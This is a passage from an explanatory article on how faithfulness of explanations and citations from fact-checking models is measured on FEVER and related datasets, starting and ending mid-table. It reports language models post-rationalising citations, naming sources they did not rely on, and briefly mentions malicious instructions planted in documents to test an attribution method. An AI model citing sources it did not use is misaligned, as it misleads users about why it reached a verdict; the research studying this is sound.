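| A, B and D | 18 | 0.90 |
| A, B and C | 19 | 0.95 |
| A and B | 1 | 0.05 |
| B and C | 7 | 0.35 |
| C and D | 6 | 0.30 |
| A and D | 5 | 0.25 |
| One sentence or none | 0 | 0.00 |

Each of three explanations weights the sentences differently, and its two highest-weighted sentences become its rationale. To measure infidelity, the tester deletes one sentence at a time.

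| Rationale | Weights for A, B, C, D | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.60, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| B and C | 0.10, 0.20, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.064 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| C and D | 0.10, 0.05, 0.20, 0.15 | 0.070 | 0.70 | 0.95 |

Each explanation scores better on one measure. The weights that produce the explanation "A and B" perfectly predict the effect of deleting any single sentence, but the verifier's confidence is only 0.05 when it sees just those two sentences. Adding a sentence never lowers its confidence, so this result doesn't depend on the verifier counting supporting sentences as evidence against the claim.

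The measures disagree because the effect of each evidence sentence on the model's confidence depends on which other sentences are present. If each sentence added a fixed amount of confidence, the rationales whose deletion lowered confidence most would also preserve the most confidence when kept alone, so comprehensiveness and sufficiency would always rank rationales of the same evidence identically. Weights with zero infidelity would also identify the best rationale. FEVER contains many claims with redundant evidence and many that need several sentences together, so a verifier trained on it could often depart from this additive pattern.

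Comprehensiveness and sufficiency also can't rank two rationales differently when the rationales split the evidence exactly between them. Keeping A and B is the same as deleting C and D, so one run of the verifier gives both the sufficiency of "A and B" and the comprehensiveness of "C and D". The two rationales that the measures disagree about in the table, "B and C" and "C and D", overlap.

Infidelity depends on which deletions the tester chooses. If the tester deleted C and D together, the weights behind "A and B" would predict a drop of 0.15, but the actual drop would be 0.95. The same explanation would then have a poor infidelity score.

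### Consistency across languages

The proof doesn't show how often measures disagree in practice. Zaman and Belinkov (2022), in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, compared erasure scores with a measure that deletes nothing. They started from a principle of Jacovi and Goldberg's, that an explanation method is unfaithful if it explains similar inputs and outputs differently, and used translations as the similar inputs:

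1. Give a multilingual model the same text in English and in another language.
2. Score the words in each version with an attribution method.
3. Match the words with an automatic alignment tool. For example, "8pm" matches the German "20 Uhr", so the scores for "20" and "Uhr" are added together.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between the English scores and the matched scores, then average over texts and languages.

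They tested two multilingual models on XNLI, a translated dataset of sentence pairs with the same task as SNLI. The other languages were Bulgarian, German, Spanish and French. The table shows some of the results. Gradient methods produce many numbers for each word, which a researcher can either average or combine into an overall magnitude.

| Attribution method | Cross-lingual consistency (higher is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
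|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input, magnitude | 0.72 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Layer activation, magnitude | 0.70 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Integrated gradients, magnitude | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Shapley values | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| Gradient times input, average | 0.06 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| LIME | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.29 |

Across the attribution methods, the standard deviation was 0.25 for cross-lingual consistency but only 0.01 for comprehensiveness and 0.02 for sufficiency. Zaman and Belinkov conclude that erasure scores can't properly distinguish the methods, because unfamiliar inputs add noise that hides the differences. They also think erasure unfairly favours methods such as Shapley values, which work by removing words.

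The standard deviations are weaker evidence than they look, because the measures use different scales. Recording people's heights in metres instead of centimetres makes the standard deviation a hundred times smaller, but it doesn't make the people harder to tell apart. That depends on how large the differences are compared with the measurement error. The comparison also lacks a random ranking, which would help to show how much of each scale is in use.

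The measures also agree more than would be expected from the standard deviations. In the published scores for 13 versions of the attribution methods, cross-lingual consistency has a rank correlation of about 0.69 with comprehensiveness and 0.45 with sufficiency. The rank correlation between comprehensiveness and sufficiency is about 0.21. These figures are rough because several versions are closely related, but a correlation of 0.69 would be surprising if comprehensiveness were mostly noise.

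A method can also be consistent without being faithful. One that always highlighted people's names would score well on cross-lingual consistency, whatever the model was doing. Layer activation has a similar problem. It measures how strongly part of the network responds to each word, and its scores are the same whichever output the researcher wants to explain. It came second on cross-lingual consistency but had the worst sufficiency of all 13 versions, so the erasure test may have detected a weakness that the consistency measure missed.

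Another objection is that a model may process a translation differently from the original. Consistency was between 0.36 and 0.41 for the four main languages, but 0.27 for Swahili, 0.25 for Urdu and 0.14 for Thai, where the models were also less accurate. Zaman and Belinkov compared the models' internal representations and concluded that translations count as similar inputs, but similar representations don't guarantee that a model uses the same words. Zaman and Belinkov trained their models for the task only in English, and a verifier trained that way might learn to rely on "did not" in English claims without applying the same shortcut in German. A faithful method would then correctly highlight different words in the two languages and get a lower consistency score as a result.

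*Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) reports similar disagreement on tasks that combine images and text. Adapted versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency mostly disagreed with a third score, called Attribution-Similarity.

### When the tester knows what the model used

A tester can check highlights more directly if they know where a model's answer came from. Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025) set up such a test for question answering in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*. They first asked a language model a question without any supporting text, to find out what it would answer from parametric knowledge, and then asked again with a passage that contradicted that answer.

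In one example, the model learned in training that the football club Newport County has its headquarters in Newport, but the passage places them in Ankara. If the model answers "Ankara", it must have used the passage, and if it answers "Newport", it relied on its memory. Other versions give the model either an irrelevant passage or two passages with different answers, in which case its answer shows which passage it used.

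The researchers tested five open language models with up to about 7 billion parameters. They compared three established kinds of highlight with a new one, MechLight. A language model has many attention heads, small units that each distribute attention over the text differently. MechLight finds the head that most favours the model's answer over the rival answer, then highlights the tokens that this head attends to.

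One of their tests measured how much the importance scores of the top five tokens reveal about whether an answer came from the passage or from memory. The table compares the typical result for a single contradictory passage with comprehensiveness on World Capital, a dataset of false statements about capital cities. The comprehensiveness scores use logarithms of probabilities, so they can exceed 1.

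| Highlight | Uncertainty about the source removed | Comprehensiveness, Qwen2.5-7B | Comprehensiveness, Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing one token at a time | 19.8% | 122.7 | 113.6 |
| MechLight | 16.5% | 119.3 | 104.2 |
| Integrated gradients | About 9% | 118.0 | 114.5 |
| Attention | About 9% | 127.9 | 96.4 |

For Qwen, attention had the best comprehensiveness but revealed little about where the answer came from. For Pythia, it did badly on both measures. MechLight was the best method overall at revealing which text the models used, but it ranked third or fourth on comprehensiveness in all eight published comparisons. It did better on sufficiency, ranking first in four of the eight.

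Sun and colleagues find it surprising that attention and integrated gradients do well on erasure tests but reveal so little about the source. They also see a possible link between faithfulness and usefulness, because replacing one token at a time does fairly well on both. Sun (2026) includes this study in a doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, and takes the more cautious view there that highlights can be highly faithful and still be poor indicators of context use.

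This test is an imperfect standard, even though the source of each answer is known. MechLight has an advantage because it must be given both candidate answers to choose an attention head. Someone who already knows that the model would answer "Newport" from memory and "Ankara" from the passage can tell where the answer came from without any highlight.

The result also depends on what the highlight is tested for. Integrated gradients revealed little about the source but were good at finding the answer within the passage. Sun and colleagues measured this by reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the answer token ranks first, 0.5 if it ranks second, and so on. The median was 0.345 for MechLight, 0.310 for integrated gradients and 0.175 for replacing one token at a time. But a model that copies "Ankara" may also need the club's name to find the right sentence. Including the name can raise a highlight's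 comprehensiveness score, but reciprocal rank depends only on where the answer ranks.

The controlled passages revealed a position bias that average erasure scores can hide. When a model received two long passages, integrated gradients and single-token replacement tended to favour the later one, while attention and MechLight tended to favour the earlier one. The bias remained when the researchers swapped the passages, and it could come from the models, the methods or both. A fact-checker who gives a verifier several documents should therefore try them in a different order before trusting a highlight in one of them. All the methods also became less accurate as passages got longer.

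This approach doesn't transfer directly to FEVER, because the model doesn't copy a verdict such as "refuted" from the evidence. Schuster and colleagues' reversed-fact pairs are a partial substitute. If a verifier changes its verdict when the evidence changes and the claim stays the same, it must have used some of the words that changed. A good highlight should include at least some of those words.

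### Predicting the verifier's verdict on FEVER

*Simulatability* is how well someone can predict a model's output with the help of its explanations. Sun and colleagues measured it, along with erasure scores and agreement with people, when they compared single tokens, token pairs and phrase pairs on FEVER. They trained models called simulators to predict the verifier's verdict, instead of asking people to predict it. One simulator received the claim and evidence with highlights, and another received the same text without them. The simulatability score is the difference between their F1 scores.

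The table shows the results for single-token highlights. Agreement is measured as average precision against the words that people marked.

| Attribution method | BERT: gain in F1 | BERT: agreement with people | BART: gain in F1 | BART: agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 3.9 points | 58.1% | 6.7 points | 59.4% |
| Attention | 2.2 points | 56.9% | 1.6 points | 52.2% |
| Integrated gradients | 1.7 points | 61.1% | 0.7 points | 57.6% |

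For BERT, Shapley values helped the simulator most, integrated gradients agreed best with people, and attention had the best comprehensiveness. For BART, Shapley values did best on all three measures. Whether the measures agree can therefore depend on the verifier, even when the dataset and attribution methods are the same.

Simulatability and comprehensiveness also gave different rankings of highlight types. Phrase pairs had the best simulatability in nine of the 12 combinations of dataset, model and attribution method, but never the best comprehensiveness. On FEVER, for example, with attention as the attribution method, they raised the F1 of BERT's simulator by 5.2 points, compared with 2.2 for single tokens. Sun and colleagues suggest that whole phrases give the simulator useful context but also include words that contributed little to the verdict. The comparison is imperfect because they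 used only the top phrase pair to test simulatability but up to three pairs in the erasure tests.

A high simulatability score doesn't prove that a highlight is faithful. The simulator receives highlights that an attribution method chose after the verifier had reached its verdict, so the choice of words can encode the verdict. Sun and colleagues assume that highlights taken from the input add no information about the verdict, but Puli and colleagues' definition of encoding shows why this may be false. Earlier research found that trained simulators gave results similar to human studies, but a model may detect patterns in highlights that a human reader would miss.

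### Is one of the measures faulty?

The simplest explanation for the disagreement is that at least one measure doesn't work properly, and there is evidence against each. Erasure scores can depend on how a verifier responds to damaged text, layer activation did suspiciously well on cross-lingual consistency, and highlights can help a simulator by encoding the verdict. Diagnosticity is one attempt to find out which measures work best.

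Faults can't explain all of the disagreement, though. In the four-sentence example, every confidence is exact and all three measures work as defined, yet the best explanation still depends on which measure is used. Better replacement functions or more familiar inputs would not remove this kind of disagreement.

If faulty measures are the main problem, a fact-checker should test a measure before using it. One way is to apply it to two verifiers whose behaviour is known. The first is trained on claims alone, so it has never learned to use evidence, and the second reliably changes its verdict when the evidence is reversed. If the measure gives both verifiers' evidence highlights equally good scores, it can't show whether a verifier used its evidence. Cross-lingual consistency might fail this test, because highlights can be stable across languages even when the verifier ignores the highlighted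 text.

### Do they measure different properties?

A second possibility is that each measure works but detects something different. In the Tarn Bridge example with the plaque, the traffic sentence alone gets poor comprehensiveness but good sufficiency, and both scores are correct.

Sun provides indirect evidence for this view from chain-of-thought reasoning, the step-by-step text that a language model writes before its answer. One study in the thesis trained models to score better on one measure of whether this reasoning was faithful. Their scores on other measures didn't consistently improve, and Sun concludes that the measures capture distinct aspects of faithfulness. However, the models could also have learned to exploit the measure they were trained on, so the result doesn't rule out faulty measures.

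This view can be tested, so it can't be used to excuse just any bad score. If it is right, comprehensiveness and sufficiency should disagree more often on FEVER about claims with redundant evidence than about claims that a single sentence settles. If they disagreed equally often about both, noise would be a more likely cause.

A fact-checker who accepts this explanation should report comprehensiveness and sufficiency separately. Averaging them would hide whether a highlight is enough for the verdict but replaceable, or necessary but incomplete.

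### Does faithfulness depend on how people use the highlight?

Shanklin and colleagues argue for a third explanation. They think the measures share one general idea of faithfulness, that an explanation should make an accurate claim about the model's behaviour. But they think this idea is incomplete until someone specifies the claim. A highlighted sentence, for example, could mean that the verdict depends on the sentence or that the sentence is enough to produce the verdict.

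They support this by rewriting eight existing measures in a common form with three parts: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what counts as a good response from the model, and how to combine the results. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency, for example, differ in what the tester removes and in whether a fall in confidence counts for or against the explanation. On this view, further research won't find one correct measure for every purpose, because people have to choose the three parts to suit what they are using the measure for.

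The main example is the notice that US lenders must send when they refuse credit, stating the principal reasons. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Missed payments add 3, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A method that divides joint effects equally gives the first two factors 2 each, so a notice with room for two reasons lists missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed factor. The notice may fairly describe how much each factor contributed, but it isn't the best guide for an applicant looking for a mistake to correct.

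The same conflict arises when two evidence sentences support a claim only in combination. Dividing the credit between them could rank both below a less important sentence, even though an error in either would undo their joint support for the verdict. An editor deciding which sentence to double-check needs to know the effect of removing each one rather than its share of the credit.

Shanklin and colleagues' finding that the eight measures share one idea of faithfulness partly reflects which measures they included. Their common form covers only measures that judge an explanation by comparing the model's outputs on different inputs. They exclude tests that retrain the model, and cross-lingual consistency doesn't fit either, because it compares explanations instead of outputs. Disagreements between the eight measures and these others could still come from different ideas of faithfulness.

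For a fact-checker, this explanation means deciding what the highlight is for before choosing a test. The table gives some possibilities.

| What the user wants to know | What the highlight must show | A suitable test |
|---|---|---|
| Would the verdict survive if this source were withdrawn? | The verdict depends on the source | Delete everything from that source and see whether the verdict changes |
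| Can I check the verdict by reading only this sentence? | The sentence is enough for the verdict | Keep the claim and that sentence, and compare with the claim alone |
| Which sentence should I double-check first? | The weights predict the effect of losing each sentence | Infidelity, deleting one sentence at a time |
| How will the verifier judge similar claims? | The highlights reveal a pattern that people can learn | Simulatability with human readers, on new claims without highlights |

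The purpose of a test should also determine its details. For example, when testing the effect of a withdrawn source, the tester should delete all of that source's sentences, even if the verifier highlighted only one, because a real withdrawal would remove them all. A developer should make these choices before seeing any scores. Otherwise, the developer could easily pick whichever of several legitimate measures favours the product.

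## How are language models that cite evidence tested?

Deleting a source and asking again is also a common way to test a fact-checker built on a large language model. The model can cite the sentences that support its verdict, so the tester gets a rationale without an attribution method. It can also return "not enough information" when the evidence is removed. But if it learned the answer in training, it can give the right verdict without any evidence.

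A model that already knows the answer can write it first and then attach a source that seems to fit. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call this *post-rationalisation*. They distinguish a correct citation, where the source supports the statement, from a faithful one, where the model relied on the source. In their experiment, up to 57% of citations were unfaithful.

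In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) looked for the same behaviour in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. They gave it a question and five passages, copied four words of its answer into a passage it had not cited, and asked again. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about Ledger. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary. Citations moved to the altered passage for 9% to 15% of statements on three Wikipedia-based datasets and for 3% on a dataset of web pages. This shows that a few matching words can change which source a model cites, but it doesn't prove that the original citation was unfaithful, since the added words give the model some reason to cite the new passage.

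Their study also shows why such tests need a control. In one version, the researchers added the words to passages that the model had already cited for a different statement, so the baseline citation rate, without the added words, was 100%. With the added words, the rate was 79% to 90%. If the researchers hadn't known the baseline, they could have mistaken this for widespread post-rationalisation. For a deletion test, the equivalent control is to delete irrelevant sentences of the same length.

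### Deleting citations round by round

Deng and colleagues developed a deletion test for verifiers that cite their evidence, called Fact-Ablated Evaluation (FAE). It works as follows:

1. Give the verifier a claim and a document, and record its verdict and the sentences it cites.
2. Delete the cited sentences and ask about the same claim again.
3. Delete whatever the verifier cites this time, and continue until there have been four rounds of deletion.
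4. After each round, calculate the share of claims that still get the annotated verdict.

The test uses only claims that annotators labelled as supported or refuted. Ideally, the verifier labels these claims correctly at first and switches to "not enough information" once its cited sentences are removed. That switch counts as an error, so accuracy should start high and fall to nearly zero.

Let a₀ be the accuracy with the whole document and a₁ to a₄ the accuracy after each round. The three scores are:

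immediate sensitivity = 1 − a₁ / a₀

end-state retention = 1 − a₄ / a₀

ideal offset = 1 − (a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + a₄) / 4

Higher scores are better for all three. The name "end-state retention" is confusing because a high score means the verifier retained few of its correct verdicts.

Immediate sensitivity can be calculated from comprehensiveness by replacing the verifier's probability with 1 when its verdict is correct and 0 otherwise. Average comprehensiveness is then a₀ − a₁, and dividing it by a₀ gives immediate sensitivity. For example, if accuracy falls from a₀ = 80% to a₁ = 20%, average comprehensiveness is 0.60 and immediate sensitivity is 0.75.

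FAE counts verdicts, so the tester doesn't need the model's probabilities. FAE compares each verdict with the annotated verdict instead of the verifier's original one, so a verifier that corrects a mistake after a deletion gets a worse score. It has no counterpart to sufficiency because the verifier never receives the cited sentences alone.

### The results on FEVER

The table gives results for five models without special training and for two versions of Llama that the researchers trained on FEVER. Standard fine-tuning used claims with their full evidence, while REAL (Rigorous Evidence Ablation Learning) also trained the model to answer "not enough information" when the evidence was missing. The accuracy figures after deletion are calculated from the published scores. For Llama-3.1-8B, 83.08% × (1 − 0.4379) is 46.7%.

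| Verifier | Accuracy, full document | Immediate sensitivity | Accuracy after one deletion | Accuracy after four deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.08% | 43.79 | 46.7% | 26.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 87.24% | 54.91 | 39.3% | 19.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 81.94% | 59.95 | 32.8% | 13.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 83.19% | 66.95 | 27.5% | 3.8% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 80.78% | 75.15 | 20.1% | 1.3% |
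| Llama, standard fine-tuning | 96.18% | 10.75 | 85.8% | 85.6% |
| Llama, REAL | 95.66% | 99.06 | 0.9% | 0.0% |

Llama-3.1-8B still gave the correct verdict on about 47% of claims after the sentences it had cited were removed. The standard fine-tuned version was the most accurate verifier in the table when it had the whole document, but it was also the least affected by the removal, still giving the correct verdict on about 86% of claims.

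Accuracy fell for the untrained models and REAL mostly because they abstained. Verdicts switched directly between "supported" and "refuted" in at most 1% of FEVER cases.

In the table, four of the five untrained models lost more than half of their correct verdicts after one deletion, and two had almost none left after four. These results don't support Deng and colleagues' broad conclusion that current language models rely more on parametric knowledge than on the evidence they receive. The models are also small or older, so the figures may not apply to the strongest models of late 2026.

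### Did the models already know the answers?

To support their explanation, Deng and colleagues compared the neurons in Llama that were most active when it judged claims from evidence with those most active when it judged them from general knowledge. The two sets overlapped by 73.3%, but each contained neurons that the other lacked. The researchers interpret the neurons found only in the general-knowledge set as a sign of parametric knowledge. However, the general-knowledge condition also had different instructions and no document, and either difference could have activated different neurons.

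They also recorded the model's internal state just before it wrote its answer. As they deleted evidence, the original Llama's state moved towards the state it had when given only the claim, while the REAL version's state moved less. Some movement is expected, because removing sentences from a document makes the input more like the claim alone. On Climate-FEVER, a dataset of claims about climate change, the internal-state results for the two versions overlapped, even though their immediate sensitivity was 37.14 and 95.58. The internal measure therefore doesn't fully explain the difference in behaviour.

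Other studies confirm that language models can often judge claims without evidence. In *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, Bakke and Heggelund (2025) gave Llama 3.1 claims without evidence. The model answered "not enough evidence" for nearly half of them and reached a verdict on the rest. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) reports that every model it covers scored above chance on every dataset when given only the claim, with the best results on Climate-FEVER. Adding the annotated evidence raised accuracy by up to 20 points on FEVEROUS but only modestly on HoVer, a dataset of claims that require several pieces of evidence.

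The benefit of evidence can vary just as much across datasets for a single model. In *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026), the small model Phi-4-mini averaged 69.1 without evidence and 76.5 with retrieved evidence over nine datasets, on a scale where 100 is perfect. Evidence raised its score from 53 to 72 on AVeriTeC. On the Cities dataset, it scored 96 without evidence and 95 with it.

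These studies show that a model could have answered from memory, but not that it did so in a particular case. Repeating FAE with claims about invented people and places, or about events after the model's training, could test this. If Llama still kept many of its verdicts, memory couldn't be the reason. Deng and colleagues did not report such a test.

### Evidence left in the document

A verifier may also keep its verdict because the remaining text still supports it. Llama cited only 69.4% of the annotated evidence sentences, so nearly a third of them remained after the first deletion of its cited sentences. Documents also contain evidence that FEVER's annotators never marked. Thorne and colleagues advised annotators to spend no more than two or three minutes on each claim. Volunteers later reviewed a sample of the sentences retrieved by competing systems and found 308 new sets of evidence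 for supported and refuted claims, including 280 single sentences that were enough on their own, according to *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (2018).

Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2022), in *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence*, measured how often leftover evidence justifies an unchanged verdict. They deleted sentences from FEVER's annotated evidence and collected 200 cases in which BERT, RoBERTa and a related model, ALBERT, all kept their correct verdicts. People then judged whether the remaining text was still enough:

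| Judgement of the remaining evidence | Cases |
|---|---|
| Enough, because the deleted sentence was irrelevant | 61 |
| Enough, because other text repeated the information | 20 |
| Not enough | 119 |

The verifiers were therefore right to keep their verdicts in about 40% of these cases and wrong in about 60%. If the same proportions applied to Llama, leftover evidence would justify about 19 of the 47 percentage points of accuracy that it kept after one deletion. This estimate is rough because the older verifiers received short annotated evidence instead of whole documents, which probably contain more repetition.

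The later rounds of FAE help separate the effects of leftover evidence from those of parametric knowledge. A verifier that ignores the document should be equally accurate after one deletion and after four. The standard fine-tuned Llama nearly was, with accuracy of 85.8% after one and 85.6% after four. Gemini's accuracy fell from 20.1% to 1.3%, so most of the verdicts it kept after the first deletion depended on text that later rounds removed. Some of this fall could also be due to abstention, which may be more likely when a document becomes very short. The original Llama's accuracy fell from 46.7% to 26.7%. Leftover evidence may explain much of that fall, while parametric knowledge is a more likely explanation for the verdicts that remained.

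Evidence left in the text after the first deletion can't explain the gap between the two fine-tuned versions. The model cited 85.1% of the annotated sentences after standard fine-tuning and 85.9% after REAL, so the deletion removed about the same share of the known evidence from both. Yet one version almost always kept its verdict, and the other almost never did.

### An answer missing from the training data

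A simpler explanation for that gap is that Deng and colleagues excluded claims labeled "not enough information" from standard fine-tuning. Every training example taught the model to choose "supported" or "refuted", and none taught it to abstain, even when it couldn't determine the answer.

The original Llama's results support this explanation. Fine-tuning raised its accuracy after the first deletion from 46.7% to 85.8%, but probably didn't teach it enough new facts to explain such a large rise. More likely, Llama stopped abstaining and began to guess, using what it already knew and clues in the wording of FEVER's claims. This can't explain why the models that hadn't had this fine-tuning also kept some of their verdicts.

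Deng and colleagues did not test a version of Llama trained on ordinary "not enough information" claims but not on documents with their evidence removed, which would have been a useful comparison. When they removed these shortened documents from REAL's training data, immediate sensitivity fell to 10.80, but the change also removed every example of abstention.

The older verifiers provide a partial answer. Ordinary examples of abstention weren't enough, since Atanasova and colleagues had trained the models on all three FEVER verdicts, including "not enough information", and the models still missed the lack of evidence in the 119 cases above. Adding training examples with parts of the evidence deleted and the label changed to "not enough information" helped. It raised RoBERTa's F1 from 59.10 to 69.58 on a test of whether the remaining evidence was sufficient, without reducing accuracy on ordinary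 FEVER claims.

### How REAL changes the score

REAL uses two versions of each training example. With the full document, the model must give the correct verdict and cite the evidence. With the evidence sentences removed, it must answer "not enough information" and cite nothing. The training loss adds the two parts together:

loss = −log P(correct verdict and evidence | claim, full document) − log P("not enough information", no evidence | claim, shortened document)

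The second part would train the model incorrectly if the shortened document still contained good evidence. Deng and colleagues therefore asked three other language models to find supporting sentences, and added to the annotated evidence any sentence that at least two of them chose. To address the same problem, Atanasova and colleagues had earlier changed a label only when two other verifiers agreed that the remaining evidence was insufficient.

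Hase and colleagues also used shortened copies in their counterfactual training but kept the original verdict as the label. With those labels, the verifier learns to give the more common verdict for similar claims when the deciding evidence is missing. In the earlier example of claims containing "did not", this default made comprehensiveness 0.15 for a refuted claim but 0.75 for a supported one. REAL teaches the verifier to give each verdict a probability near zero, say 0.01, on the shortened document. If its confidence with full evidence is again 0.95, comprehensiveness is 0.94 for both claims.

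REAL therefore largely removes the influence of the default verdict, which is an advantage over training with the original labels. But a developer can raise comprehensiveness from 0.15 to 0.94 by changing the label on the shortened copies, even if the verifier treats the full document the same way.

REAL's near-perfect sensitivity is also unsurprising, because its training closely resembles the test. But the behaviour transferred to other kinds of documents. On Climate-FEVER, which the model had not trained on, REAL reached an immediate sensitivity of 95.58, against 3.92 for standard fine-tuning.

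That gain came with lower accuracy on the full Climate-FEVER evidence, at 74.86% with REAL compared with 84.45% with standard fine-tuning. A version trained with the added evidence labels but without the shortened documents reached 84.79%, so the labels didn't cause the drop. Training on documents with missing evidence may have made the model abstain too often when the evidence was scattered or incomplete. Some of those abstentions may have been reasonable, but the test counted all of them as errors because it excluded claims labelled "not enough information".

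### Using evidence or noticing its absence

A verifier could pass FAE without checking whether its evidence supports or refutes the claim. It might look for a sentence on the same subject as the claim, abstain if there isn't one, and otherwise answer from what it learned in training. Deleting the sentence would change its verdict every time, so its immediate sensitivity would be perfect.

The standard fine-tuned Llama was still right on 85.8% of claims after its cited sentences were removed. A verifier that only checked whether a relevant sentence was present might do about as well. REAL reached 95.66% with the full document, so it probably used the content of the evidence for some claims, but possibly for as few as one in ten.

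The model might also have learned to recognise the deletion itself, for example from a gap in the sentence numbers or an abrupt change of subject. Deleting irrelevant sentences would test this. If REAL still abstained, it would be responding to the deletion itself rather than to the missing evidence. Deng and colleagues report no such control.

Changing the evidence is a more direct test than deleting it. Consider their example claim that Queen is a British rock band formed in London, and suppose the tester changes the supporting sentence to say that the band formed in Leeds. Three kinds of verifier would respond as follows:

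| Evidence about where Queen formed | Reads the evidence | Checks only for a relevant sentence | Ignores the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| London | Supported | Supported | Supported |
| Deleted | Not enough information | Not enough information | Supported |
| Leeds | Refuted | Supported | Supported |

Deletion exposes only the verifier in the last column, while altering the sentence also exposes the one that checks for relevance and then answers from memory. Schuster and colleagues' reversed-fact pairs use the same idea, and running REAL on them would show much more clearly whether it uses the content of its evidence.

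### Swapping evidence on FEVER

Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026), in *Decodable but Not Faithful*, trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that predicts the verdict from a model's internal states. They then used evidence swapping on FEVER, keeping each claim fixed while replacing its evidence with a passage that called for a different verdict, and recorded which verdict the probe predicted. They did not measure how the verifier's written verdict changed.

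The tests covered GPT-2 and a small network trained from scratch. The probe used internal states from either the evidence alone or the whole input.

| Model and text used by the probe | Probe accuracy | Matches the new evidence | Matches the original verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, evidence only | 44.1% | 45.8% | 23.4% |
| GPT-2, whole input | 83.6% | 34.4% | 44.6% |
| Small network, evidence only | 44.0% | 42.2% | 31.0% |
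| Small network, whole input | 99.0% | 98.2% | 1.4% |

Ananthula and Kumarappan conclude that the evidence-only probe is less accurate but better isolates sensitivity to evidence, because the whole-input probe can use shortcuts in the claim. The GPT-2 results fit this interpretation, since the whole-input probe more often kept the original verdict.

The small network's whole-input probe can't have relied on the claim alone, because it matched the new evidence 98.2% of the time although the claim had not changed. The 99.0% accuracy is also suspiciously high for a four-layer network without pretraining. In the tests by Atanasova and colleagues, RoBERTa, a larger pretrained model, reached an F1 of only 88.69 on the same three verdicts. One possible explanation is that the probe's text included the verdict itself.

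The evidence-only probe has a more basic limitation, because it has to predict whether a passage supports a claim without any information about the claim. These models process text from left to right, and the evidence comes before the claim, so the internal states for the evidence can't reflect the claim. The probe can do better than chance only if some kinds of passage tend to go with particular verdicts. Its predictions match the new evidence 45.8% of the time, which is close to its ordinary accuracy of 44.1%, as expected from a probe that classifies each passage on its own.

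The experiment therefore does little to show whether a verifier compares claims with evidence. Keeping the claim fixed and swapping the evidence is still a good design, but the tester should record the verifier's written verdict.

### Finding citations by deletion

Deletion can also find the sentences that influenced an answer, without relying on the model's own citations. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, do this in four steps:

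1. Make shortened versions of the document, giving each sentence a 50% chance of deletion.
2. For each version, calculate the probability p that the model would write its original answer.
3. Convert p to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), which have no upper or lower limit.
4. Fit a weighted sum that predicts the log-odds from which sentences are present, with a penalty that sets most weights to zero.

The weights become the sentences' importance scores. The method is similar to LIME, but it doesn't favour versions close to the original document. In one example, 32 shortened versions were enough for a 98-sentence document, because only a few sentences affected the answer.

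ContextCite looks for the sources that caused a statement, even if they don't support it. If a verifier misreads a sentence and returns the wrong verdict, ContextCite can still identify that sentence, even though nothing in the source may support the verdict. To test ContextCite on cases where the cause was known, researchers planted malicious instructions in documents. It ranked those instructions as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

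Repeated evidence can make the weighted sum inaccurate. In the Tarn Bridge example with the plaque, the verifier's confidence is 0.95 with both sentences that give the opening year, 0.94 with one and 0.35 with neither. Deleting one sentence from the full document lowers the log-odds by only 0.19. A weighted sum fitted to all four combinations gives each sentence a larger weight, 1.78, because the fit also includes cases where the other sentence is already missing. The weights show that both sentences matter, but the sum predicts a confidence of 0.54 with neither, well above the actual 0.35. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest leaving some shortened versions of the document out of the fit and using them to check its predictions.

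Deletion can also change the meaning of the remaining text. If a document says that John lives in Boston, that Charlie lives in New York, and that "he" sometimes visits San Francisco, deleting the sentence about Charlie makes "he" appear to mean John. ContextCite may also give a low score to a sentence that clearly supports a fact if the model already knows that fact from training. That low score is correct when the test is whether a verifier used its evidence.

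### Training a model to cite better

Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, use deletion to choose and train citations. For a statement r, a document C and cited sentences E, the score is:

reward = log P(r | E) − log P(r | C without E)

This reward is comprehensiveness minus sufficiency, computed with log probabilities, and the probability with the full document again cancels out. If a verifier gives its verdict a probability of 0.90 with only the cited sentence and 0.40 without it, the reward is log(0.90 / 0.40), or about 0.81.

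The researchers started with a version of Llama-3.1-8B that could already cite sentences. For each statement, they generated ten possible citations and kept the one with the highest reward, which raised citation F1 from 73.8 to 77.5 on a benchmark of questions about long documents. Training the model to prefer the selected citations, then choosing among ten again, raised F1 to 79.1. These scores were based on GPT-4o's judgments of whether the cited sentences supported each statement, and didn't involve deletion. Because they didn't measure whether the model used the cited sentences, the improvement doesn't show that the citations became more faithful.

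Training on this reward can simply produce longer citations. The highest-scoring citations tended to be slightly longer than the originals, and a model trained on them could learn to cite more text instead of better text. To prevent this, Chuang and colleagues added random nearby sentences to the rejected citations when these were shorter. On HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that require several documents, this correction made a large difference:

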